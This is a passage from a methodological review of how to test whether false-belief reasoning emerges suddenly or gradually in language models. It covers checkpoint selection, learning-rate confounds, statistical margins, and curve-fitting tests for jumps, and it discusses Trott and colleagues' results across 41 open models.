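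A fairer comparison would use the OLMo 2 13B checkpoint that had taken as much computation as the finished Pythia 12B, at about 280 billion tokens, less than 6% of the way through training. If that checkpoint already passed the test, differences in data or design would be a better explanation for Pythia's failure. But the larger OLMo 2 models improved only towards the end of pretraining, which supports the explanation that Pythia had too little training. Differences in data or design could still matter, because more than 95% of OLMo 2's text comes from filtered web pages, a very different mixture from the Pile, which Pythia was trained on.

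### Which checkpoints to test

A false-belief study doesn't need to test all 154 Pythia checkpoints at every model size, but the spacing between the checkpoints it tests determines which changes it can detect.

Evenly spaced checkpoints miss early changes. In PolyPythias, measures of grammar and word meaning began to rise at around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, a researcher would have only one from that period. The usual remedy is logarithmic spacing, in which the token count at each checkpoint is a fixed multiple of the count at the previous one.

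Logarithmic spacing, by contrast, leaves large gaps late in training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten log-spaced checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from 1 billion tokens to about 4 trillion. Each has about 2.5 times the tokens of the one before, so the last gap runs from roughly 1.6 trillion to 4 trillion. That may be enough detail for the study's comparison of models with brain activity. But if an ability appears late in training, the whole change could fall within the last gap, and a gradual rise would look the same as a jump.

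Sampling checkpoints only from early in training is even riskier. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints per model, none from beyond the first trillion tokens. This keeps the sampling comparable across families but covers only a fifth of OLMo 2 13B's main pretraining stage.

Combining doubling intervals with evenly spaced later checkpoints works better than doubling alone. For OLMo 2 7B, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 512,000. The next doubling would fall after the end of training, so the study adds steps 600,000, 700,000 and 800,000, and several more close to the end. Without these additions, the final checkpoint would be the only one from the last 45% of training.

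A researcher can also work in two passes, first testing about 20 checkpoints and then every available one around any sudden change in scores. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does something similar with Pythia, using 20 checkpoints for most sizes but all 154 for the smallest model, which takes little compute to run. It helps to check which checkpoints exist before planning the tests. Schaeffer and colleagues had to start at 84 billion tokens for the first-generation OLMo 1B because its developers had accidentally lost the earlier checkpoints.

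*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) runs every model in 32-bit precision because of a known problem with the 16-bit precision that EleutherAI used to train Pythia. The choice could matter when two answers have nearly equal probabilities, so a study should use the same precision throughout and report it.

### Why a checkpoint is not a smaller finished model

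It is tempting to treat OLMo 2 13B after 2.5 trillion tokens as a model that was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The difficulty is the learning rate. Developers start with a high rate, so that the model learns quickly, and lower it as training goes on, so that the parameters settle. After a short warm-up, OLMo 2 13B's rate followed this curve:

learning rate = peak × [0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πt/T))]

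Here t is the number of tokens so far and T is the planned total of 5 trillion. The learning rate was at 99% of its peak after 280 billion tokens, 55% after 2.5 trillion, and 10% at the end. A model with a planned total of 2.5 trillion tokens would have reached 10% by 2.5 trillion, and would probably have predicted text better than the checkpoint from the longer run does. Comparing OLMo 2 13B at 280 billion tokens with the finished Pythia 12B therefore puts OLMo at a slight disadvantage.

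Whether intermediate checkpoints can stand in for finished models depends on the question. Magnusson and colleagues left checkpoints out when they fitted a curve of loss against computation, because the learning rate would have distorted it. But for ranking collections of training text, checkpoints did as well as finished models trained with the same amount of computation. Very early checkpoints need more care, even for ranking. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that they can favour a model only because its final layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, learned faster.

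For claims about emergence, the problem is most serious late in training. If false-belief scores rise over the last trillion tokens, the cause may be the extra text or the falling learning rate. A researcher with enough computing power could separate the two by taking an earlier checkpoint, lowering its learning rate over a short additional run on the same kind of text, and testing it again. If its scores also rise, the extra trillion tokens weren't necessary for the ability.

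A model's last checkpoint isn't always its best. In PolyPythias, accuracy on several benchmarks fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every model size below 410 million parameters. Studies that test only finished models can therefore underrate the small ones and make performance appear to rise more steeply with size.

### Base models and post-trained models

Testing whether an ability comes from reading text requires base models, but a released base model may have been trained on more than ordinary text. After the main pretraining stage, OLMo 2 goes through a shorter stage called mid-training. Its developers switch to a selected mixture that includes instructions with answers and artificial maths problems, and they lower the learning rate to zero. They do this several times with the data in different orders, then average the resulting models' parameters. If the released base model does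 better than the last pretraining checkpoint, any of these changes could be the reason. The last pretraining checkpoint is therefore better for studying what a model learns from ordinary text.

OLMo 2 is also useful for studying post-training, because the institute released a version after each main training step. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate versions after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses, and after direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse responses. The final version was also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers can compare these versions at each model size to see which step changes a false-belief score.

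For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained one version to reason at length and another to answer directly, both from the same base model. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter version that skips the first two post-training steps and uses only reinforcement learning. Giving all three the same stories would show how much each kind of post-training adds, but Olmo 3's two sizes are too few to show how that changes with scale.

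### The gap to the strongest models

Models with public checkpoints are weaker than the strongest current models. The strongest models have already mastered the classic false-belief stories, whereas OLMo 2's scores were still rising late in pretraining. Researchers can use open suites to study the order in which abilities develop and how much training text each one takes, but not how good the abilities eventually get.

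The highest score among models of the same size can rise quickly. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the post-trained OLMo 2 32B scored 4.6%. Olmo 3.1 Think, a later model of the same size that reasons before answering, scored 80.6%. So scores that level off in one suite may only show the limit of that suite's training methods.

Researchers can extend a curve to larger scales with open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, but they lose some control because the developers release the finished parameters and not the training data. Qwen 2.5's developers gave a maximum of 18 trillion training tokens and declined to publish the figure for each size, so the training compute calculated for those models is an upper estimate. Such models belong on the chart as separate points, because a line joining them to OLMo 2 would make differences in data and post-training look like differences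 in scale.

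## Deciding whether a curve contains a jump

Suppose a researcher tests four sizes of one model family on the 192 false-belief passages by Trott, Jones and colleagues, and they score 50%, 52%, 55% and 66%. The last increase could be a real jump, a lucky score, the steep part of a smooth curve, or the result of a training run that happened to go well. To tell these apart, the researcher has to estimate the error in each score and then compare curves with and without a sudden change.

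### How far a score can move by chance

A new set of passages written to the same design would give slightly different scores. If a model's answers to the passages are independent, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is accuracy and n is the number of passages. When answers within a scenario are related, n is the smaller, effective number of passages.

| What the score covers | Effective number of passages | Margin at 50% accuracy |
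|---|---|---|
| All passages, answers independent | 192 | 7 points |
| One combination of belief state and knowledge cue, answers independent | 48 | 14 points |
| All passages, answers within a scenario correlated at 0.3 | 35 | 17 points |
| All passages, answers within each of the 12 scenarios moving together | 12 | 28 points |

The margin for a difference between two unrelated scores is about 1.4 times as large as the margin for a single score. The 11-point rise in the example is just above the 10-point margin that applies if all 192 answers are independent, but below the 23-point margin that applies with a correlation of 0.3.

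Because both models take the same test, it is better to compare them passage by passage than to treat their scores as unrelated samples. Suppose the larger model gets 20 passages right that the smaller one gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 10. The difference is 5.2 points, and its margin is 5.5 points instead of 10. This still assumes that the passages are independent. To allow for passages from the same scenario being related, the researcher can draw 12 scenarios at random with replacement, recalculate the difference between the models, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin, though with only 12 scenarios it will tend to be too narrow. The same method works for log odds.

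None of these margins covers the variation between training runs that van der Wal and colleagues measured.

### The BIG-Bench emergence score

The emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used comes from the developers of BIG-Bench. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formula, which amounts to

score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

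The score is negative if the worst result comes from a larger model than the best result does. If five models, from smallest to largest, have accuracies of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.80, the range is 0.30 and the typical change from one model to the next is 0.01, so the score is 30. If the accuracies instead rise from 0.50 to 0.80 in even steps of 0.075, the score is 4.

The score is fragile because the denominator depends on tiny differences between the weak models. If the first four accuracies were instead 0.50, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.52, all well within the margin of error, the score would fall from 30 to about 9. The score also uses only the order of the models, not their sizes, so a large gain counts the same whether the last model is twice as big as the one before or, as with GPT-3, 26 times as big.

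With three models the score fails, because a steady rise scores higher than a jump. There are only two changes, so their median is the same as their mean. A rise in two equal steps scores 2, while a flat line followed by a jump scores 1.4. The score is useful for searching a large collection of tasks for candidates, but it isn't enough to decide whether a particular curve contains a jump.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tests three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers had predicted that "emotional calibration" would improve gradually, and they rejected this prediction because the differences between neighbouring sizes exceeded a threshold. They also fitted a power law to each of nine aspects of behaviour. Most fits explained 76% to 86% of the variation, and the researchers interpreted these imperfect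 fits as a sign of emergence-like jumps. But a power law with two adjustable values nearly always fits three points fairly well, and noise or a gentle curve can worsen the fit as easily as a jump can. The claim needs data from intermediate sizes, which the researchers plan to add.

### Three curves that make different predictions

"Emergent" becomes testable once a researcher writes down what each explanation predicts. For smooth growth, Krajewski and colleagues use

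−log Q = A / C^α

Here C is training computation, A and α are positive constants, and Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The formula can produce a curve that looks like emergence, so an S-shaped chart is not evidence of a breakpoint. For example, if −log Q starts at 4.6 and halves at each step, Q goes from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%.

For a curve with a breakpoint, they use a "broken" power law:

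Q = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The exponent is −c₀ well below the breakpoint d, where the last factor is close to 1, and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. Smaller values of f make the curve turn more sharply.

The third candidate, a threshold in training loss, comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. If L is the loss and η is the threshold, then

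Q = g(L) if L is below η, and 0 otherwise

where g rises as the loss falls. This predicts that models of different sizes start to improve at the same loss, even if they reach it after different amounts of training.

A breakpoint or threshold is not necessarily a jump. If g starts at zero and climbs slowly, the chart bends where improvement begins, but there is no single size at which the ability appears nearly complete. Either a bend or a jump would make a forecast from the smaller models wrong, but only a jump supports the stronger claim that the ability appears suddenly.

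### Comparing the curves

A curve with more adjustable values will always fit the data at least as well, so the comparison has to penalise them. One common measure is the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), for which lower is better. It adds this penalty to the measure of misfit:

penalty = 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where k is the number of adjustable values and n the number of data points. With eight models whose measurement error is known, the smooth formula has two adjustable values and a penalty of 6.4. The broken formula has six and a penalty of 96. With seven models, its penalty involves dividing by zero. Most studies of psychological abilities have too few sizes in any one family to test for a breakpoint this way.

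Fixing the criteria before seeing the results prevents a researcher from choosing whichever test gives the preferred answer. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) fitted a power law to the loss of small models trained on eight amounts of text, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. Its five criteria, specified in advance, included a better AICc than simpler curves and accurate prediction of the loss at each amount of text when the fit excluded that amount.

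None of their main fits met all five. One explained 96.5% of the variation, but its AICc was 71.9, worse than the 58.5 for a straight line on a logarithmic axis. When they left out one amount of text at a time, typically no more than two of the eight predictions came within two standard deviations. A high percentage of explained variation is therefore a poor test of a formula. The failure of a power law doesn't imply a jump either, since the straight line that beat it here is also smooth.

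A harder test is to predict the accuracy of larger models left out of the fit. Krajewski and colleagues fitted both of their formulas to smaller training runs and predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The smooth formula was off by 2.0 percentage points on average and the one with a breakpoint by 2.5. Each was better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the result is closer to a tie than the averages suggest. A breakpoint was usually unnecessary over this range, but the fits excluded models that scored near chance, which is where the breakpoint would be if an ability were emergent.

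A search for the best breakpoint will always find one, even when the curve is smooth, as Ho and colleagues' false alarms on simulated data illustrate. To account for this, researchers can generate many artificial datasets from the best smooth curve, with the same model sizes and measurement error, and run the same search on each. The breakpoint found in the real data should improve the fit by more than the breakpoints found in 95% of the artificial datasets do.

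The same caution applies to methods for dating a change during training, because they all assume that a change occurred. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. It fits three connected straight lines to a curve and takes the point where the first two meet as the moment of emergence. Other studies use the steepest slope or the first score above a cutoff. If accuracy at seven checkpoints is 50%, 50%, 51%, 60%, 75%, 82% and 84%, the first two lines would meet near the third checkpoint, the steepest rise comes just after the fourth, and the first score above 70% is at the fifth.

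### A threshold in training loss

Du and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that continuous scoring doesn't remove every sudden change. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens of training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch with different amounts of text.

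Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when scores were plotted against loss, but on most tasks they did not when scores were plotted against computation. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then gradually improved, which is a bend in the terms used above.

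Wei and colleagues defined emergence by model size, whereas Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Du and colleagues' definition could explain why arithmetic improved at different sizes in GPT-3 and LaMDA. More or better training text lowers a model's loss, so a smaller model can reach the loss at which the ability appears.

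Du and colleagues responded to the 2023 critique of all-or-nothing metrics by rescoring the exam questions with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The bend remained in both. The Brier score had been improving before the threshold, but they argue that this improvement did not reflect greater ability. On a question with four options, a model that ignores the question and always gives the first option a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that ignores it and gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. An improvement towards 0.75 may therefore mean only that a model has become less confident in its guesses. For a two-option false-belief question, the equivalent scores are 1.0 and 0.5.

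Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the critique's own Brier scores for LaMDA. They suspect those scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing, and the smooth curves show smaller models approaching chance, which is no evidence that the ability was growing. Even if that guess is wrong, anyone who reports Brier scores should mark the chance level on the chart.

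The evidence has gaps. Du and colleagues used continuous metrics only for the two sets of exam questions. They later report a tipping point on three BIG-Bench tasks too, but without comparing metrics. A bend in exam scores could also come from models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. Du and colleagues point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and they suggest that difficulty explains the contrast. This weakens the format explanation but doesn't rule it out.

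The value of 2.2 also can't be applied to another model family, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits words into tokens. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), later work found that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stay the same. Pythia's scores on six easier benchmarks fit this pattern, but we can't use Pythia to test the threshold because even its largest model does no better than chance on the hard benchmarks.

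A researcher studying false beliefs could take every checkpoint of several OLMo 2 sizes and plot its belief sensitivity against its loss on the same text. If all the sizes start to improve at the same loss, size helps only by lowering the loss. If the larger models start to improve at a higher loss, size also helps in some other way.

### Training runs that succeed or fail

Zhao and colleagues explain sudden changes differently. They argue that some abilities are either learned or not learned in a given training run, and that scale changes the odds of learning them. A chart with one run per model size can then show a jump even if those odds rose gradually.

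Suppose, as an invented example, that five models of increasing size have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning an ability. Training each size once would give a 57% chance of a clean jump, in which every model below some size fails and every model above it succeeds. In most of the other cases, a larger model would fail where a smaller one succeeded. The average over hundreds of runs at each size would rise in even steps.

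Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern by training small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. The two groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

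They also found a sudden change at a smaller scale. Highly successful runs first appeared when networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Networks therefore needed a minimum size to learn the task, but plotting only one run per size would have overestimated that minimum.

Training large models hundreds of times is too expensive. For a test closer to real language models, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and trained them again, with 80 different resets. The training text mixed news with questions from MMLU, a large test of academic subjects. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored about 25% or more.

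The loss on MMLU answers also fell into separate groups. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. Ordinary training loss had one peak. However, a score of 0% on these questions means that a model failed to give a valid answer, so the groups differ mainly in whether the models relearned the format.

A grammar task shows two competing solutions more clearly. Small networks learned to turn sentences into questions. Their training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The simpler rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With three layers, accuracy clustered around 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to apply the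 wrong rule consistently.

Models can also answer false-belief tasks using simpler rules, such as naming the object's real location. Some runs may therefore plausibly learn to track beliefs while others of the same size don't, but nobody can tell from one run. Even three runs may miss the difference. If each has a 30% chance of learning to track beliefs, all three will have the same outcome 37% of the time.

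### Jumps hidden in an average

A smooth average can hide sudden changes. If a model learned 12 false-belief scenarios one at a time, with its accuracy on each jumping from 50% to 100%, its overall accuracy would rise by only about 4 percentage points at each step.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, 2025) looked for sudden improvements that the overall loss curve hides in a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. They split the loss by example and by direction of movement in parameter space, then grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways. In one group, 97% of the examples were digits that required carrying a 1. When they grouped examples by ordinary loss instead, such digits never made up more than 51% of a group. About 36% of the groups found with the new method improved suddenly after the overall loss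 had flattened out, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

They found similar changes for grammatical constructions in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) also suggests that a smooth loss curve can hide many separate transitions, so smooth loss is weak evidence against a jump in a particular ability. These results don't make a jump in any given ability likely, because a method that examines many groups and directions has many chances to find a steep curve. For false-belief tests, they are a reason to plot each scenario separately, though 16 passages give a margin of error of about 25 points even if the passages are independent.

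In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of the real words it wrote rose sharply, as part of a longer rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of its non-words peaked before collapsing. The loss curve stayed smooth. Because several continuous measures changed together, they concluded that the model had gone through something like a phase transition, which in physics is a change such as water turning to steam.

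Their measures are not independent enough to support this argument. They all describe the same generated text, and by default the model generated it by always choosing the most probable character. Under this rule, a small shift in probability can change which character is chosen, and so change the text abruptly.

One of their main measures would also change without any reorganisation. They cut the text into windows of 21 words, counted the real words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. If every word has an independent chance p of being real, this ratio is 1 − p, and the same ratio for non-words is p. As p rises, the first ratio falls from about 1 and the second rises towards 1. They treat this "dispersion flip" as a sign of the transition, but a gradual rise in p would produce a gradual flip. The brief reversal they saw midway and the sharp rise in word length may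 still reflect a rapid change, but the study covers one tiny model and one small text.

### Stages that different models share

Models can also pass through stages without any sudden gain in ability. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen examined 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint separately, with three designs and between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the probability a model gave to each word from three simple measures: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence.

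All the models went through the same three phases. Word frequency first became a strong influence, then its influence declined while that of five-word sequences grew, and finally the changes slowed. At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in word probabilities. They still explained at least half at the end of training, even in the largest models. The larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier, but in another family the order was reversed. The pattern is less certain for the two newer designs, because the only models tested had 130 to 169 million parameters and little training.

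Because of these phases, raw log probabilities can be misleading. A sudden rise in the probability of "box" may only mean that the model has started to use longer word sequences. Belief sensitivity is a much safer measure because both versions of a story end in the same words. If belief sensitivity rises, the model must be using something earlier in the passage.

### The case for smooth change, and Wei's reply

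Some reported jumps have disappeared under finer measurement. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) revisits BIG-Bench tasks on which fully trained models had improved suddenly with size. Accuracy on these tasks rose fairly smoothly across training checkpoints, although it fluctuated a great deal. The probability of correct answers also rose smoothly, but Du and colleagues object that wrong answers became more probable too, and that the two probabilities diverged only near the end of training. Their objection does not affect the accuracy result.

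Smooth change is far from universal. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. Only 39% of cases closely fitted a linear trend, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. Noisy, falling and U-shaped curves also depart from a straight line, so the other 61% are not all jumps.

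Jason Wei defends the idea of emergence in his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues, as Hu and colleagues did, that people often want exactly correct answers. He adds that any rule for giving partial credit to 37 as the answer to 15 + 23 would be arbitrary, and he gives examples of curves that stay sharp under other metrics. On a task of converting text to phonetic symbols, the loss has a large kink, and several partial-credit scores on another task rise at the same threshold.

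He responds to the objection that more model sizes would fill in the curve by arguing that researchers still could not predict the rise from the flat part. Some quantities, such as GPT-4's loss, were predictable from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, while other behaviours are hard to predict even from models trained with half as much. This is a strong argument about forecasting, but a flat score may still hide progress that a better measure would detect.

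Wei accepts that a smooth measure would matter if it could predict when exact success will rise, and wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Krajewski and colleagues have since predicted accuracy well, but only from models already above chance. It is still unknown whether a smooth measure can predict the rise from models on the flat part of the curve.

### What would count as a real jump

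Belief sensitivity is the measure to examine in a false-belief test. The table shows what to expect if it jumps at a certain scale and if it grows smoothly.

| Check | Evidence for a jump | Evidence against a jump |
|---|---|---|
| More sizes or checkpoints around the change | The rise stays within a narrow range | The rise spreads out |
| Prediction of held-out larger models | A smooth curve misses by more than the margin of error | A smooth curve predicts them |
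| Each scenario plotted separately | Most scenarios change at about the same point | One or two scenarios account for the rise |
| Repeated training runs | Nearly all runs change at the same size | The share of successful runs rises gradually |
| Format questions and false-photograph stories | They improve earlier or show no matching change | They jump at the same point |

The last row needs care, because a jump that only the false-photograph stories share may still be real, though not specific to beliefs.

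A researcher should decide in advance how large a miss or how narrow a range would count as a jump, and should be ready to report that the data are inconclusive, as with GPT-4's lone high score in Kosinski's study. OLMo 2's four sizes are also too few to fit the broken power law. Its thousands of checkpoints can show whether a change during training was abrupt, but checkpoints from a single run can't replace the missing sizes.

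## False-belief results across 41 finished models

In February 2026, Trott and colleagues gave the 192 false-belief passages to 41 finished models that anyone can download. The 2022 study that introduced the passages had tested only versions of GPT-3. With more models, the researchers could test whether bigger ones are better at telling what a character believes. They also compared each model's answers with those of the 613 people from the earlier study.

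### A separate test for each model

The models came from five families: Pythia, OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Twenty were base models and 21 were post-trained. The researchers counted a model as sensitive to belief state if leaving belief state out of a regression made the regression significantly worse at predicting the model's log odds.

Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) passed this test, all with an effect in the right direction. When the researchers analysed all the models together, the log odds of the starting place were 1.5 higher on false-belief passages than on true-belief ones, with a standard error of 0.37. On average, the odds were about 4.5 times as high when the character had missed the move.

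The count of 14 sensitive models depends partly on how strict the test was. With 41 tests at the usual 5% level, about two models would pass by chance even if none were sensitive. The researchers therefore used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/41, the next below 0.05/40, and so on until one fails. After 14 passes, the next model needed a p-value below 0.05/27, which corresponds to a test statistic of about 9.7, compared with 3.84 in a study of one model. A model with a statistic of 9 would therefore count as insensitive, despite fairly strong evidence that it responds to belief state.

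In an appendix, the researchers report running seven larger models through an online service: two versions each of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and one of Qwen 2.5 72B. All seven had statistics above 6 and counted as sensitive. A statistic of 6 can pass in a batch of seven but not in the batch of 41, so comparing 14 sensitive models out of 41 with seven out of seven may exaggerate the difference between the groups. Plotting passes and failures against size could also suggest a threshold even if sensitivity rose smoothly.

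### Accuracy and size

The table gives each group's accuracy, which is the percentage of passages on which it favoured the correct place. The last column shows how much more often the group favoured the starting place on false-belief passages than on true-belief ones, in percentage points. Half the passages are of each kind, so this difference equals twice the accuracy minus 100.

| Group | Accuracy | Difference in choosing the starting place |
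|---|---|---|
| 20 base models, average | about 53% | 7 points |
| 21 post-trained models, average | 59.4% | 19 points |
| All 41 models, average | 56.4% | 13 points |
| Best of the 41 (OLMo 2 13B) | 74.5% | 49 points |
| Seven larger models run online | 57.8% to 73.4% | 16 to 47 points |
| People | 82.7% | 65 points |

The average for base models can be calculated from the other two averages. The figure for people depends on the strict exclusions. Without them, the best model would score higher than people.

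Trott and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted accuracy from the logarithms of a model's parameter count and training tokens, and from whether it was post-trained. Only parameter count had a significant effect. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size (95% interval roughly 4 to 12). The three features together explained 44% of the variation in accuracy, so models of similar size often scored quite differently.

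The best model, OLMo 2 13B, was far from the largest. It did better than OLMo 2 32B and all seven of the models run online, some of which have more than five times as many parameters. GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter base model had scored only 60.4% when Trott, Jones and colleagues used a slightly stricter method, marking the word to which it gave the highest probability. The order of the two OLMo models may not be reliable, however. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* used the same passages and reports averages of 64% for the 13B model and 73% for the 32B model at the last checkpoint of the main pretraining stage. The earlier checkpoint or that study's correction for word boundaries could have changed the order.

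### Why the trend does not settle whether the ability emerges

The results are consistent with gradual improvement and wide scatter, but the researchers did not test for a breakpoint. A straight line fitted to the scores will show a steady gain per tenfold increase in size even if the gain comes all at once. Suppose four models with 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters score 50%, 50%, 50% and 74%. Their average is 56%, and a straight line through the scores rises by 7 points per tenfold increase and explains 60% of the variation. These figures are close to the real ones, even though all of the gain in the invented data comes between the two largest models.

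Differences between families make the trend harder to interpret. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 contributed only one size each, so comparisons of size within a family come from the other three. One of those, Pythia, scored at chance at every size in a later study by some of the same researchers. The 8-point slope therefore combines families in which size mattered with at least one in which it apparently didn't. It may also reflect other differences between the families, such as their training data.

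The lack of an effect of token count is weak evidence for the same reason. Every Pythia model was trained on the same number of tokens, while OLMo 2 models were trained on at least ten times as many. Token count therefore mostly identifies the family, and with only five families, its effect can hardly be separated from those of other differences between them. The regression also treated the effects of size and token count as separate, so it could not detect whether one depends on the other. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* found such an interaction in OLMo 2 and Pythia, where extra parameters helped only when a model had been trained on enough text.

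The lack of a post-training effect needs similar caution. Post-trained models scored about 6 points higher on average than base models, but Pythia, which has only base models, lowers the base average. A fairer test would compare each base model with its own post-trained versions. *Traces of Social Competence* comes closer to this by accounting for differences between model families, and its 17 models did improve with post-training.

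Trott and colleagues also checked whether the sentence-completion format had put post-trained models at a disadvantage. When they rephrased the passages as questions in the format each model's developer had used in post-training, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%. The best models did not improve, so the sentence-completion format is unlikely to explain why they scored below people.

The 41 models are also not independent of one another. A passage-by-passage comparison in another appendix shows that models from the same family tend to give similar answers, and several are post-trained versions of one base model. The regression on size treats the models as independent, so its standard error is probably too small. The upward trend is still credible, because *Traces of Social Competence* also reports it after adjusting for family. In that study, though, larger models did better on false-belief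 passages but worse on true-belief ones, a difference that average accuracy can't show.

A more direct test would use belief sensitivity, which the researchers already estimated for each model to decide whether it passed. Plotting these estimates against size, with a separate line for each family, would avoid both the pass mark and the information lost by scoring accuracy. Each family would still have too few sizes to locate a breakpoint with any confidence.

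### How well models predict people's answers

Trott and colleagues also tested whether a model's log odds could account for people's answers. They predicted each person's answer from the model's log odds and the wording of the passage, then checked whether adding the character's belief state (whether the character saw the move) improved the prediction. It should not improve if people's answers depend only on patterns in language that the model has learned.

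Adding the character's belief state to a regression that predicted people's answers from a model's log odds greatly improved the fit for all 41 models, with test statistics from 123.6 to 195.4, and for the seven larger ones. When the regression already included the belief state, adding a model's log odds gave a test statistic of about 10 at most. People's answers therefore depended heavily on what the character saw, and the models captured only part of this.

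This test is hard to pass. A model could track beliefs well and still fail because it is biased towards some words for reasons that don't affect people. For example, if it has a strong bias towards "fridge" over "garage", its log odds won't accurately reflect its sensitivity to belief, and the belief state will still help predict people's answers. Failing the test shows that a model's log odds don't fully account for human behaviour, but not that the model lacks any particular ability.

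Larger models predicted people better. The log odds from the best model, a post-trained OLMo 2 13B, explained 26% of the variation in people's log odds, and each tenfold increase in model size added about 9 percentage points. Larger models also predicted more of the differences between people's answers that belief state and wording did not explain, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.03).

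Even a perfect model could not have explained 100% of the variation in the observed shares of answers, because only about three people answered each passage. If people had an 82.7% chance of being right on every passage, roughly 30% of that variation would be chance, so the 26% should be compared with a ceiling nearer 70%. The best model is still far below that ceiling, which in this simplified case could be reached using only a label for whether the character saw the move.

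*Traces of Social Competence* gives one reason why large models don't match people more closely. The adults found true-belief passages slightly harder than false-belief ones, and this difference is much greater in large models.

Trott and colleagues conclude that learning from text can produce some sensitivity to beliefs, but that people may also need something else, such as social interaction, experience of the physical world or an innate capacity. The amount of text strengthens their case, since Trott, Jones and colleagues estimated that a child hears between 30 and 110 million words by the age of ten, while OLMo 2 13B was trained on about 5 trillion tokens. But the conclusion applies only to the models tested, which did not include the strongest commercial ones. Those now solve the classic stories, although they receive so much training beyond plain text that their success would not show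 what text alone can teach.

### Why "thinks" changes the answer

Half the passages end with what a character "thinks" and half with an action, such as going to get the book. Trott, Jones and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 favoured the object's original location after "thinks", whether or not Sean had seen the move. The 2026 study looked for the same effect in the 41 models and in people.

People's odds of choosing the starting place were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after an action, which would raise an even chance to about 73%. For the median model, the odds were 2.9 times as high, and the human effect fell at the 49th percentile of the models. By contrast, the effect of belief state was larger in people than in any model. Trott and colleagues infer that patterns in language could be enough to explain people's response to "thinks", but not their response to what the character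 saw.

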